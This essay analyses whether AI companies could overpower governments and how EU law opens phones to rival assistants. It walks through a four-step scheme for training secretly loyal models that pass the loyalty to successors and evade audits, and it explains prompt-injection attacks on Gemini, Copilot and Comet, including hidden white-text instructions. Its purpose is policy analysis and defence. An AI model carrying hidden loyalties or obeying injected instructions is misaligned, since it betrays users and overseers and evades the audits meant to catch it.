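In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who writes about forecasting AI and its risks, explains how one AI company could get far ahead of the others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years, and a lead that small doesn't matter much while progress is slow. But if AI takes over AI research and makes it much faster, rivals only a few months behind could have vastly weaker systems.

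A simple calculation shows how much faster it would have to be. Suppose the leader's capability, on some scale, doubles every D months, and its closest rival follows the same path L months behind. The leader's advantage is then

leader's capability / rival's capability = 2^(L/D)

| Time for capability to double | Advantage with a 3-month lead | Advantage with a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
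| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times |

If progress becomes twice as fast, the advantage from a three-month lead grows from 1.2 times to 1.4 times, which is hardly enough to overpower a country. If progress becomes twelve times as fast, the same lead gives an advantage of 8 times. Cotra's argument therefore depends on research becoming many times faster while the rival stays months behind. Nobody knows how large an advantage would be decisive, and there is no agreed scale for measuring it.

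The rival could close the three-month gap by hiring the leader's staff, copying its methods or stealing its model. But the leader could extend its lead by keeping its best AI researchers to itself. Hadshar also accepts that runaway progress might never start, or might end soon enough for others to catch up. If developers relied less on expensive training and more on giving models more computing time for each answer, more companies might reach the frontier.

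### How fast Anthropic is moving

The best evidence on the speed of research comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and the companies that build them. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

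The estimate draws on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on the index have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than theirs.

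METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. On a simple reading, progress would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without AI and was about twice the old rate with it. A doubling is far below the twelvefold increase in the table. But if AI is causing the speed-up, better AI could cause a larger one. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets METR's report as finding no bottleneck that would prevent this.

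The result is still only indirect evidence about political power, because well-specified tasks have clear measures of success and persuading a general to support a coup does not. The acceleration may not be giving Anthropic a lead either. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) quotes a September essay in which Amodei wrote that AI was starting to improve itself in this way across the industry, and that developers should slow down. If all developers speed up together, the leading ones may stay the same number of months ahead. rahulxyz doubts that the companies mean what they say about slowing down, since they have kept releasing more capable models.

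Outsiders may find it hard to tell if one company gets far ahead of the others. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable for anyone who worries about a race, but the redactions leave the public relying on a small group of evaluators whom the company allowed to see the evidence. METR says that even those who saw it could interpret much of it in several ways.

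Evaluators can also disagree with the company about how close it is to danger. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Models that stay inside the company

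The public models are close in capability. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one broad index and trailed it by three points on another. No company could dominate a government with a lead that small.

Axios reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than those they had released, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest ones could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

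These employees want to prevent accidents and misuse, but they could end up creating the situation Cotra fears. A company with exclusive use of superhuman AI could give it any task, including developing weapons that might threaten the US military. Customers wouldn't have the same AI to defend themselves, and rivals might not know how far behind they were.

Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally. That would stop a company from keeping the best AI to itself, but it could also force the release of a model that its developers can't control. Requiring companies to give vetted outsiders access, as Anthropic does with Mythos, would be safer, but it would protect the public much less if the company could choose the outsiders.

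### A company outgrows its government

In Cotra's main scenario, a company gains power because the government depends on its AI for defence. If criminals and foreign armies use AI, the police and the military will need AI to stop them. If one company's AI is much better than any other, they will need that company's AI. The company's leaders could then threaten to withdraw it, or train it to follow their orders instead of the government's.

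An AI company might be able to take power without selling the government anything. Hadshar suggests that a company with a large enough advantage in hacking could disable a country's military AI systems, or take them over and use them in a coup. Mythos Preview found flaws in every major operating system, which makes this somewhat less far-fetched, although breaking into an ordinary computer is very different from commanding an army. With a still larger advantage, a company might use superhuman persuasion to get people to hand over power, or secretly build a military force. Hadshar admits that this sounds like science fiction.

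A company could also become too rich for governments to control. According to Hadshar, no company currently earns as much as 1 percent of the world's GDP, and no country earns more than a quarter. Even if a company's share doubled every year, it would take nearly five years to grow from 1 percent to a quarter. A government would have plenty of time to notice and to tax the company or break it up, so this route seems much less likely to succeed unless the company can also influence politicians or the information they receive.

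### Company leaders ally with a head of government

A company that wants political power has to overcome its own government, which is much easier if the head of government helps. The company would supply AI that obeys orders human officials might refuse, and the head of government would supply legal authority and command of the armed forces.

Hadshar gives the example of a head of state who pushes for the AI systems in government and the military to be loyal to him rather than to the constitution. The systems might work well for years. If he later cancelled an election, many of the officials who would have resisted might no longer have jobs, and the AI systems that had replaced them would do what he wanted.

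This could happen even if the company didn't have a large lead over its competitors. The head of government would only need AI good enough to replace uncooperative officials and soldiers. But someone would have to train the systems to do this, so developers who refused could be a serious obstacle, unless the government could turn to a more willing supplier.

### AI that is secretly loyal to one person

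*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns about how a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state who demanded personal loyalty from military AI would probably attract attention, but secret loyalties are one way to avoid that. Hadshar describes how the chief executive of an AI company might use them.

1. The chief executive tells the company's AI systems to train the next model to serve his interests while appearing to behave normally.
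2. That model helps to build its successor and gives it the same loyalty. The process continues through later generations.
3. The government and the armed forces start using the company's models, perhaps because no other company's are nearly as good.
4. The chief executive orders the models to seize control. Alternatively, he has them quietly ignore certain orders and obey others, so there may never be an obvious coup.

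The first step would be difficult in a company where hundreds of people work on training and can inspect each other's changes. It would be easier if AI did most of the research and only a few people could give it instructions. The third step would be harder if the government bought models from several companies, because a loyalty hidden in one company's model wouldn't give that company's chief executive control of the other models.

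An auditor could also look for the loyalty before the government used the model. Hadshar considers audits and better internal security fairly promising, but warns that testers may not find a loyalty hidden by AI much more sophisticated than their own. This is another reason the size of the lead matters.

Davidson and colleagues compare these coups with the more familiar fear that AI will seize power for itself. In both cases people build superhuman AI and it takes over, but in a coup it acts for a small group. Making AI obedient wouldn't prevent such a coup, but auditors looking for hidden aims in a model might find ones that someone put there as well as ones it developed accidentally.

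They think someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to take over the country that leads in AI first. After a successful coup in the United States, that person would still have to defeat or dominate other countries, some of which have nuclear weapons.

### What the 23 percent estimate means

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, published in Forethought's newsletter, Torges (2026) estimates a chance of about 23 percent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. He counts a group as in control if it can choose civilisation's long-term direction and nobody can remove it. Routes that involve only the leaders of AI companies account for about 8 of those 23 percentage points.

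Both figures apply only if superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and developers have solved the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Someone who thinks there is a 60 percent chance of superintelligence this century, and a 50 percent chance of solving alignment if it comes, would multiply each figure by 0.6 and 0.5. The overall chance then falls from 23 percent to about 7 percent, and the chance through company leaders alone falls to 2.4 percent. These estimates exclude the risks that arise if alignment fails.

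Torges reached these numbers by combining gut estimates with a simple mathematical model whose inputs were also gut estimates. He gave each route a range, such as 2 to 10 percent for an autocratic leader whose country overtakes the democracies in AI, and added up the midpoints. He says the total could reasonably be a few points lower, or about 25 percent if he included less likely routes.

Torges's estimates depend especially on his assumption that there is a 70 percent chance some country gains enough of an advantage to dominate all the others. Lowering that to 35 percent would make nearly every route about half as likely. It would affect comparisons between the routes much less, so his ranking is probably more useful than his total. He thinks most of the danger involves a head of government. The two routes he considers most likely are an autocracy overtaking the democracies and a democratic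 leader allying with an AI company.

Torges also leaves out cases in which power concentrates without anyone deliberately seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence as businesses and governments replace them with AI, one sensible decision at a time. A company that refused to replace people would lose out to competitors that did, and the winners could use their profits to influence politics and culture. But this might not leave a small group in charge, because the owners of AI could also lose control of it.

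### Whether a government can stop a company

Torges gives company leaders only 8 percent, mainly because their government can see them becoming too powerful and has the means to stop them. A dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department shows how such government intervention might work. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot" for the risks of concentrated power.

In February 2026, the Defense Department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Defense Department six months to phase them out. The department also declared the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI almost immediately announced its own agreement with the department and said it contained similar limits.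 Anthropic challenged the government's actions in court.

The government was able to punish one of the world's leading AI companies. In June, it also got Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours by sending a letter. Anthropic's employees, offices and bank accounts are subject to American law, as are many of the data centres it rents. A company that can't keep selling its main product when the government objects is far from being able to overpower the state.

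But the Defense Department could drop Claude because OpenAI had models of similar quality, and it still allowed itself six months to do so. If Claude had been so far ahead that the military couldn't defend the country without it, a ban would have hurt the government more than Anthropic. The dispute is therefore good evidence that governments can control AI companies when several have similar models, but weak evidence about what would happen if one company had a decisive lead. It also suggests that a government should avoid depending on one supplier long before that supplier becomes dangerous.

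A government also has to want to intervene. In September, the White House endorsed a "morally binding" pledge by AI companies. The pledge gives no public authority the power to impose sanctions, according to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026). A head of government who has joined forces with a company has no reason to stop it.

### Whether state control reduces the danger or moves it

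Anthropic's restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons covered tools that could help a leader rule without much cooperation from other people. The leader could use surveillance to find opponents and autonomous weapons to fire on them, without relying on soldiers who might refuse. Anthropic's refusal to drop the restrictions resembled an army officer's refusal to follow an illegal order, although the department insisted that it wanted Claude only for lawful uses. If a government can make every supplier drop such restrictions, it has removed one of the remaining obstacles to abusing its power.

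The department also had a serious argument, that an elected government shouldn't need a company's permission to carry out lawful operations. Voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive as they can a president. If Anthropic's models became indispensable, its right to refuse would amount to a veto over national defence, and the public would have to trust the company to use it only against abuses.

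Linch, a commenter on Cotra's post, thinks that partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering the state. The president and his officials might then decide what the most capable AI is trained to do and who may use it. This would deal with the danger from an independent company, but it could make the other routes easier. If nationalisation removed all of the 8 points that Torges gives to company leaders alone, but raised the probability of the remaining routes by half, from about 15 points to 22.5, the total would be 22.5 percent, compared with about 23 percent before.

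Nationalisation might not reduce the company's power. In a fictional scenario that Hadshar uses, the US government puts all American AI development under a council of officials and company executives. The leading company, Apex AI, gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. When the president wants to block Apex's merger with a competitor, the council's economic models predict disaster and he gives up. The government has formal control but depends on Apex to predict the effects of using it.

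State intervention is more likely to reduce concentration if somebody outside the government can still refuse or object. For example, Congress could pass a law, subject to court review, that requires every developer to admit inspectors. Several companies would stay in business, and they could challenge an inspector who abused the job. A secret order giving one official exclusive use of the best model would only transfer unaccountable power from a company to that official.

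Cotra's second proposal would apply to both. It would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and to have internal controls that stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly changing this. The same training could make a model refuse a president who ordered it to help cancel an election. The training would be less useful if the president could change the law first, or if the law was unclear and his officials decided how the model should interpret it. Someone independent would also have to verify the training, and would probably need to see the kind of confidential information that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

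## Whether opening phones to rival AI assistants endangers users

Someone has to decide which AI assistants are trustworthy enough to read people's messages and act for them on a phone, and at present that is mostly Apple and Google, which also make their own assistants. EU law requires both companies to give rival assistants the same access as their own. Apple says this would let other companies' assistants steal data and delete files, and it has kept its new Siri AI off iPhones in the EU. Google has until August 2027 to open most of the relevant parts of Android.

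### What an assistant needs from a phone

Suppose the person who wants to move a dentist's appointment to Thursday uses Claude instead of Gemini on an Android phone. Claude would need four things from the phone, which the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* calls invocation, context, actions and resources.

The user has to be able to call up the assistant. Gemini responds to "Hey Google" even when the screen is off. A rival that can't listen for its own phrase works only after the user opens its app, which doesn't help someone who is driving.

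Claude then needs to see the calendar, and perhaps the dentist's last email, to find out which appointment the user means. Android gives Google's services a single place to search the data that apps have stored on the phone, so they don't have to query each app separately.

To change the appointment, Claude has to act in another app. Some apps offer functions for this, such as "schedule a meeting". For apps that don't, the assistant can use Android's screen automation to open the app in a separate virtual window and operate it as a person would, leaving the user free to do something else.

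Finally, the assistant needs enough memory and processing power to do all this quickly, and it has to keep running when the user switches to another app.

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the Commission's Android decision, points out that a gap at any one of these stages is enough to make a rival uncompetitive. For example, if Claude can read a user's calendar but can't change it, the user may as well use Gemini.

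The same powers determine how much damage an assistant can do. The programmer Simon Willison has described a "lethal trifecta" for AI agents: access to private data, exposure to content that strangers wrote, and a way to send information out. An assistant that reads the dentist's email, checks the calendar and writes back has all three.

### How prompt injection works

In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content that an assistant will read. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a pancake recipe and add the ingredients to a shopping list. The recipe page contains a line in white text on a white background that tells AI assistants to add nine pineapples as well. A person looking at the page won't see the line, but the assistant will read it. If the assistant mistakes the line for part of its instructions, it will add the pineapples to the list.

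Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. A well-written database program, for example, will never run what a customer types in the name field as a command. A language model, by contrast, receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as text in the same stream, and has to infer from context which parts to obey. Developers train models to ignore instructions in web pages and emails, and add filters to catch suspicious text, but these measures only make attacks less likely to work.

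When Anthropic began trials of its agent for the Chrome browser in August 2025, it reported on 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without its new safeguards and 11.2 percent with them. In November 2025, it reported a rate of about 1 percent for a newer model with better safeguards, against an attacker that tried many techniques, and said this was still a meaningful risk. The two tests used different attacks, so they don't show exactly how much the agent improved. They are also at least a year old, and current models may well do better.

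A low attack success rate can also reflect weak attacks more than a strong defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks. For most of them, the attack success rate originally reported was near zero. When the researchers designed attacks for each defence, they got past most of the defences more than 90 percent of the time.

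Even a 1 percent success rate is high if attackers can try many times. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, an attacker has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. An attacker who sends one malicious email to each of a million users would expect about 10,000 successes.

### Whether the owner's own assistant is safer

This kind of attack has worked on both Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. In *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), Nassi, Cohen and Yair hid instructions in Google Calendar invitations. When a user asked Gemini about the week's events, it read the hidden instructions, and the researchers could make it open the user's window shutters and switch on a boiler. They told Google before publishing, and Google added defences. The same year, the security company Aim found that a single email could make Microsoft's workplace Copilot leak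 company data without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft has fixed that flaw.

Siri AI also has to read messages from strangers to be useful, so it is exposed to the same type of attack, though we can't infer from this how often one would succeed. Private Cloud Compute keeps Apple's staff from reading a request, but a model can follow a malicious instruction just as easily on a private server.

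Apple and Google have an advantage because they can fix the assistant and the phone's permissions together. But the most useful protection is probably for the operating system to ask the user before the assistant sends a message or makes a payment. This works with any assistant, but less well if the phone asks so often that people approve everything without reading.

Another danger of opening a phone is that the company behind an assistant may be dishonest or careless with data. Siri AI builds an index of the user's communications and other data. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* quotes Apple executive Greg Joswiak, who has stressed this danger, as warning that a third party with similar access could read all of someone's messages and delete their photos without their knowledge. A user who trusts Apple avoids that risk by using only Siri.

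How much a rival assistant adds to the risk of prompt injection depends on whether people use it instead of the platform owner's assistant or alongside it. Suppose Gemini and a rival each have a 1 percent chance of obeying a hidden instruction in a particular email. Switching to the rival leaves the user's risk at 1 percent, but letting both read the email raises it to about 2 percent if they fail independently, because the attacker needs only one of them to fail. Adding a badly made rival could raise the risk much more.

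### The Digital Markets Act and its exception for integrity

The Digital Markets Act applies to gatekeepers, companies the Commission has designated because many businesses have to go through them to reach users. Each designation covers particular products. Apple is a gatekeeper for iOS, iPadOS, the App Store and Safari, but not for macOS. Google is a gatekeeper for Android, Search, Chrome and five other services.

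Article 6(7) of the law covers interoperability, the ability of one firm's product to use another's functions. If Siri can use a feature of iOS, Apple must let other companies' services use it too, free of charge. The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* says the Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the law, or up to 20 percent for repeated violations.

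As an exception, a gatekeeper may take measures to protect the "integrity" of its operating system, virtual assistant and other features if the measures are strictly necessary, proportionate and properly justified.

The Commission has read this exception narrowly. In March 2025, it told Apple how to open iOS to other companies' devices, such as headphones and smartwatches. According to Wolters Kluwer, the Commission distinguished integrity from security and privacy, and concluded that EU legislators had considered and rejected cybersecurity and data protection as justifications. It also said that Apple couldn't restrict other companies merely because it didn't trust any company but itself, since outsiders can't verify whether Apple trusts someone.

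This reading works better for headphones than for assistants. Malicious software that alters iOS clearly damages its integrity. But if a hidden instruction gets an assistant to email someone's bank statements to a stranger, iOS may have worked exactly as Apple designed it. The user is seriously harmed, but it isn't obvious that the integrity of iOS was damaged. Data-protection law still applies to the assistant's maker, but that doesn't necessarily entitle Apple to keep the assistant off iOS.

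### The dispute over Siri AI

On 8 June 2026, Apple announced Siri AI and said that iPhone and iPad users in the EU wouldn't get it with that year's software release. EU users would still get it on Macs and the Vision headset, but not on the Apple Watch, which needs a paired iPhone to run it. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) claims that EU regulators wanted the company to give any AI system "nearly unlimited access" to a user's device, including the power to read and send messages, make purchases and act in any app without the user's continuing oversight.

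Apple said it had offered a safer solution called Trusted System Agent, an intermediary through which other assistants could use the same features as Siri AI. Presumably a rival assistant would have sent Apple's software requests to find a message or press a button, and the software could have blocked dangerous ones. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU and roll out the intermediary over 18 months. It said the Commission rejected this and every other proposal it made.

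The Commission disputed this the next day. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the decision to withhold Siri AI was "Apple's and Apple's only" (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). He said Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption, and compared the request to asking a police officer for an exemption from the speed limit. During those 18 months, he said, no other AI agent would have had an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users.

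The European Commission says in its written account that Apple asked for the exemption but developed no concrete proposal that would comply with the law. It adds that an exemption might have entrenched Apple's position in a new market. The Commission had acted quickly against Meta's ban on rival assistants in WhatsApp for much the same reason.

The two sides may be describing the same plan, since a gradual rollout that starts after Siri AI launches gives rivals less access than Siri until it is complete. Eighteen months is a long time in this market, and people who have taught one assistant their habits may not want to start again. But an intermediary that safely handles messages, payments and other apps takes substantial work to build, and Apple might not have been able to finish one by September. It could have offered rivals some features immediately and limited Siri AI to the same ones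 until the rest were ready. Outsiders would need to see Apple's technical proposal to judge whether it offered anything like this.

Pixel Envy finds Apple's security argument a little hollow because Apple still planned to release Siri AI on Macs, where users can already install other companies' software with relatively few restrictions. This is a good point about how much risk Apple will tolerate. But the Digital Markets Act doesn't require Apple to give other companies everything Siri has on a Mac, and Apple may reasonably think people expect more protection from a phone.

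The law does not require Apple to release a feature, so Apple can treat everyone equally by not releasing it. European iPhone users have therefore avoided the dangers Apple describes, but they have gone without Siri AI or any rival with the same abilities.

*EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, had a "constructive" call with the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, on 30 June. In mid-August, Apple still had no clear timetable, according to *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026). Cook's successor, John Ternus, said in Berlin in December that Apple wanted to offer Siri AI to everyone and was working on a way to do so that preserved privacy and security. Siri AI was still available only on Macs within the EU, according to *KI-Siri* (trend, 2026).

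### What Google has to open on Android

On 16 July 2026, the European Commission told Google what it must do for rival AI assistants on Android, the system used by about 60 percent of mobile users in the EU. It did so through a specification decision, which sets out how a gatekeeper must comply with the law without ruling on whether it has broken it. The decision is binding but carries no fine, and Google can challenge it in court, according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

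The Commission counts eleven features that Google has to open. For five of them, Google may require an assistant to be certified first.

| Purpose | Feature | Certification allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Calling up the assistant | Holding down the home button | No |
| | Saying a wake phrase, even with the screen off | No |
| Understanding the context | Searching data that apps keep on the phone | Yes |
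| | Using context to make suggestions unprompted | Yes |
| | Live input and output from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Acting | Using functions that other apps offer | Yes |
| | Operating other apps through a virtual window | Yes |
| | Changing the phone's settings | Yes |
| Computing | Using AI models already on the phone | No |
| | Installing and running its own models | No |
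| | Running in the background | No |

Wolters Kluwer counts twelve features, down from thirteen in an earlier draft. Its count seems to differ from the Commission's mostly because the two group features differently. Wolters Kluwer lists integration with Google's own services separately, while the Commission includes access to Gmail, Calendar and other Google apps under the functions that apps offer. Wolters Kluwer says the Commission dropped proactive suggestions, but that feature partly survives because rivals will be able to use context to make their own suggestions.

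Google has to open the features free of charge on all Android devices, including those from other manufacturers. When it adds a function to one of these features for Gemini, it has to give rivals that function at the same time. It can't make users go through extra steps for rival assistants, so if it wants people to confirm every purchase an assistant makes, it will presumably have to require this for Gemini as well, which would be good for security.

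The restricted features are broadly the right ones to worry about. Screen automation is especially risky because the assistant works out of sight, so the user can't see it going wrong and stop it. It is more surprising that the live microphone, camera and screen feed is unrestricted, since a dishonest company could do a lot of harm with a recording of someone's screen. Users will have to consent, under the same conditions that apply to Google, but someone who agrees to let an assistant see the screen may not think about everything that will later appear there.

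### How Google will certify its rivals

Google must publish draft terms for certification by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May. From then on it must accept applications and decide each one within four weeks. It must open the features in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest, so a company that applies promptly would have about two months between approval and launch. Google has until Android 19, and no later than 1 August 2028, to let several assistants listen for their own wake phrases at once.

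The European Commission says that Google and independent third parties will certify assistants. Those third parties may not be fully independent of Google. According to Wolters Kluwer, Google approves the certifying bodies, can revoke a certificate and appoints the body that hears appeals.

An assistant will have to reason well enough to act on what the user wants and be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which would include prompt injection. Its developer must keep up with newly discovered weaknesses and have procedures for checking how well the assistant resists them. Google can't add commercial requirements, but it has to turn these general conditions into a test. Wolters Kluwer argues that the conditions are too abstract for the Commission to check easily.

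Google may also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has a "consistent body of evidence" that the assistant's practices could cause serious and immediate harm. Wolters Kluwer complains that the decision doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be, and notes that Google's automated tools for disabling harmful apps have made mistakes before. Some emergency power is clearly necessary, since Google shouldn't have to wait for a hearing if thousands of phones start forwarding their owners' emails to a criminal. But Google could also benefit commercially from suspending a rival's assistant, especially in the week the rival launches a major new product.

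The Commission's April draft was much stricter. The European Commission's *DMA.100220* (2026) summarises it as asking for equal access to the features without extra friction for users. Wolters Kluwer says the certification scheme was added only in the final version. The draft also set deadlines in early 2027 and would have required Google to provide public versions of all its progress reports. Google now has to do this automatically only for the final report on each feature.

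The final decision also changed the requirements for application programming interfaces (APIs), the documented ways for one program to use another's functions. The draft required Google to provide APIs for some features. The final decision more often requires that rivals can achieve the same result and lets Google choose the method. This gives Google room to design something secure, but it makes cheating harder to detect. An outside developer can test whether a documented API works as promised. Without a documented API, the Commission may have to compare the rival's assistant with Google's on many tasks to find out whether they have equal access.

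Certification also seems to conflict with the Apple decision of March 2025, in which the Commission said that a gatekeeper couldn't be left to decide which companies benefit from interoperability. Wolters Kluwer thinks the most likely explanation is that the Commission considers AI agents riskier than headphones and watches. That seems right, since a faulty agent could do more harm, such as emptying a user's bank account.

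The Android decision weakens Apple's claim that EU regulators insist on opening phones without essential protections. The claim was closer to the truth when Apple made its announcement, because the Commission had published only the April draft. The final decision came five weeks later and doesn't apply to Apple, but Apple could use it to argue for a similar certification process on iPhones. The Commission would find it hard to explain why it lets Google but not Apple screen rival assistants.

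### Amazon's case against Comet

In the United States, much of the argument has been about anti-hacking law. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over the AI agent in its Comet browser. It relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids accessing a computer without authorisation, and a similar Californian law. Amazon said that Perplexity did not disclose when the agent was shopping for a person, and that the agent sent sensitive data to Perplexity's servers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026).

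A federal court in California sided with Amazon at first and issued a preliminary injunction barring Comet's agent from Amazon while the case continued. The court found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' password-protected accounts without Amazon's permission, according to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* (2026).

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the injunction on 4 August 2026. When a user asks Comet for an item, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site, according to the opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, so the court held that the user, not Perplexity, accessed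 Amazon's computers, and that Amazon was unlikely to win its claims under the anti-hacking laws.

The court also said the injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called Comet "uniquely reckless", as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported. On 10 September, the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

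Under the court's reading of the law, who accesses the website matters more than how easily someone can trick the agent, so the ruling doesn't establish that Comet is safe. Shoppers could reasonably worry about the screenshots that helped Perplexity in court, because they may show an address or past orders. Amazon's security concern also has some basis. In August 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, showed that instructions hidden in a Reddit comment could make Comet read a one-time passcode in the user's email and post it publicly.

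The ruling is also fairly narrow. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the court decided a new question on the facts of one case. A court might rule differently on an agent that logs into Amazon from its maker's own servers, even if that agent were more secure than Comet. Amazon may also be able to use other laws or technical measures to keep agents out.

Still, the decision gives users a large say in which agents they bring to a website. Users can tell whether Comet finds them good prices, but they have very little chance of judging how well it resists prompt injection. A consent screen doesn't solve this, because it can show people what an assistant will be able to read but not how likely the assistant is to follow an attacker's instructions.

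### Who should certify assistants

Google has the technical ability to certify assistants for Android, because it understands the operating system, can see attacks across millions of phones and can act within hours. But if it approves an assistant that turns out to be dangerous, people will blame Google as well as the developer, whereas rejecting a safe one takes business from a competitor and may bring some to Gemini. Even a Google employee trying to be fair would therefore have reason to be too cautious. Wolters Kluwer points out that the features that need certification are almost exactly the ones most valuable to a rival.

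The Commission has no assistant to sell, but it would probably be slow, and Wolters Kluwer doubts that it has enough staff even to supervise Google. It is also responsible for opening the market, so it may be inclined to approve assistants. Apple (2025) proposed moving enforcement of the Digital Markets Act to an independent European agency, which would have to involve the EU's data-protection and cybersecurity agencies when a decision affected their work. Apple has an interest in weakening the law, and its first choice was to repeal it, but it is reasonable to want security specialists to judge security.

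A neutral testing body would be better than either, if it had access to the operating systems and enough money to hire good attackers. The Open Markets Institute's proposal for neutral security standards would suit phones as well as Amazon. The body could define "adequately hardened" as a maximum success rate for attacks. If an assistant resists all of 300 randomly chosen attacks, testers can be 95 percent confident that attacks of that kind succeed less than about 1 percent of the time. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 attacks, which software could carry out well within four weeks.

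Gemini and Siri should undergo the same test as rival assistants, because the results would be more informative than Google's opinion of its competitors. If a rival resists attacks at least as well as Gemini, Google has no good reason to cite prompt injection when it refuses that rival access. If Gemini does badly, Google should restrict what any assistant can do until the problem is fixed.

The attacks would have to be secret and change often, or developers could train their assistants to pass. The body would also have to repeat the tests when a developer replaced the underlying model, since an assistant certified in May could be running on a different model by June. Developers shouldn't be able to choose among testing companies that compete for their fees, because they would tend to pick the most lenient one.

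Google and Apple should still be able to suspend an assistant immediately in an emergency. They would then have a few days to persuade the neutral body to extend the suspension. This would preserve the speed that makes their control useful while limiting how long they could keep a rival out on weak evidence.

Attack tests wouldn't reveal whether a company sells the messages its assistant reads, because that happens on its servers after the data has left the phone. Apple could require rivals to offer the same kind of proof about their server software that Private Cloud Compute provides. Some smaller companies would struggle to meet that standard and might need help or more time, but Apple would be holding them to a standard it had set for itself.

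## Whether customers can switch and rivals can enter

Giving Claude the same access to a phone as Gemini won't help much if people never leave the assistant they already have. If Gemini's users could move to Claude in an afternoon, Google would find it risky to let Gemini get worse or to charge shops for access to them. The risk would be much smaller if moving took months of extra work.

An AI platform is harder to leave when the customer would lose more by switching, and a company with 5,000 employees has much more to move than a person with a phone.

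### What a consumer loses by changing assistant

Suppose a woman has used ChatGPT every day for two years and is thinking of moving to Claude. She can install Claude in a few minutes and try it without giving up ChatGPT. But ChatGPT has stored that she is allergic to nuts and likes short answers, and Claude starts without this information. She also has to give Claude permission to use her calendar and email, and some of her other apps may not connect to it.

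Losing a chatbot's memory may be a smaller barrier to switching than it sounds. Suppose a customer who moves from ChatGPT to Claude spends four minutes explaining things again on the first day, and this falls steadily to zero over 60 days as Claude stores what she tells it. She loses ½ × 4 × 60 = 120 minutes in total. If Claude's better answers save her two minutes a day, she breaks even after 60 days. The loss is more serious if ChatGPT holds something she can't recreate, such as a two-year record of her symptoms.

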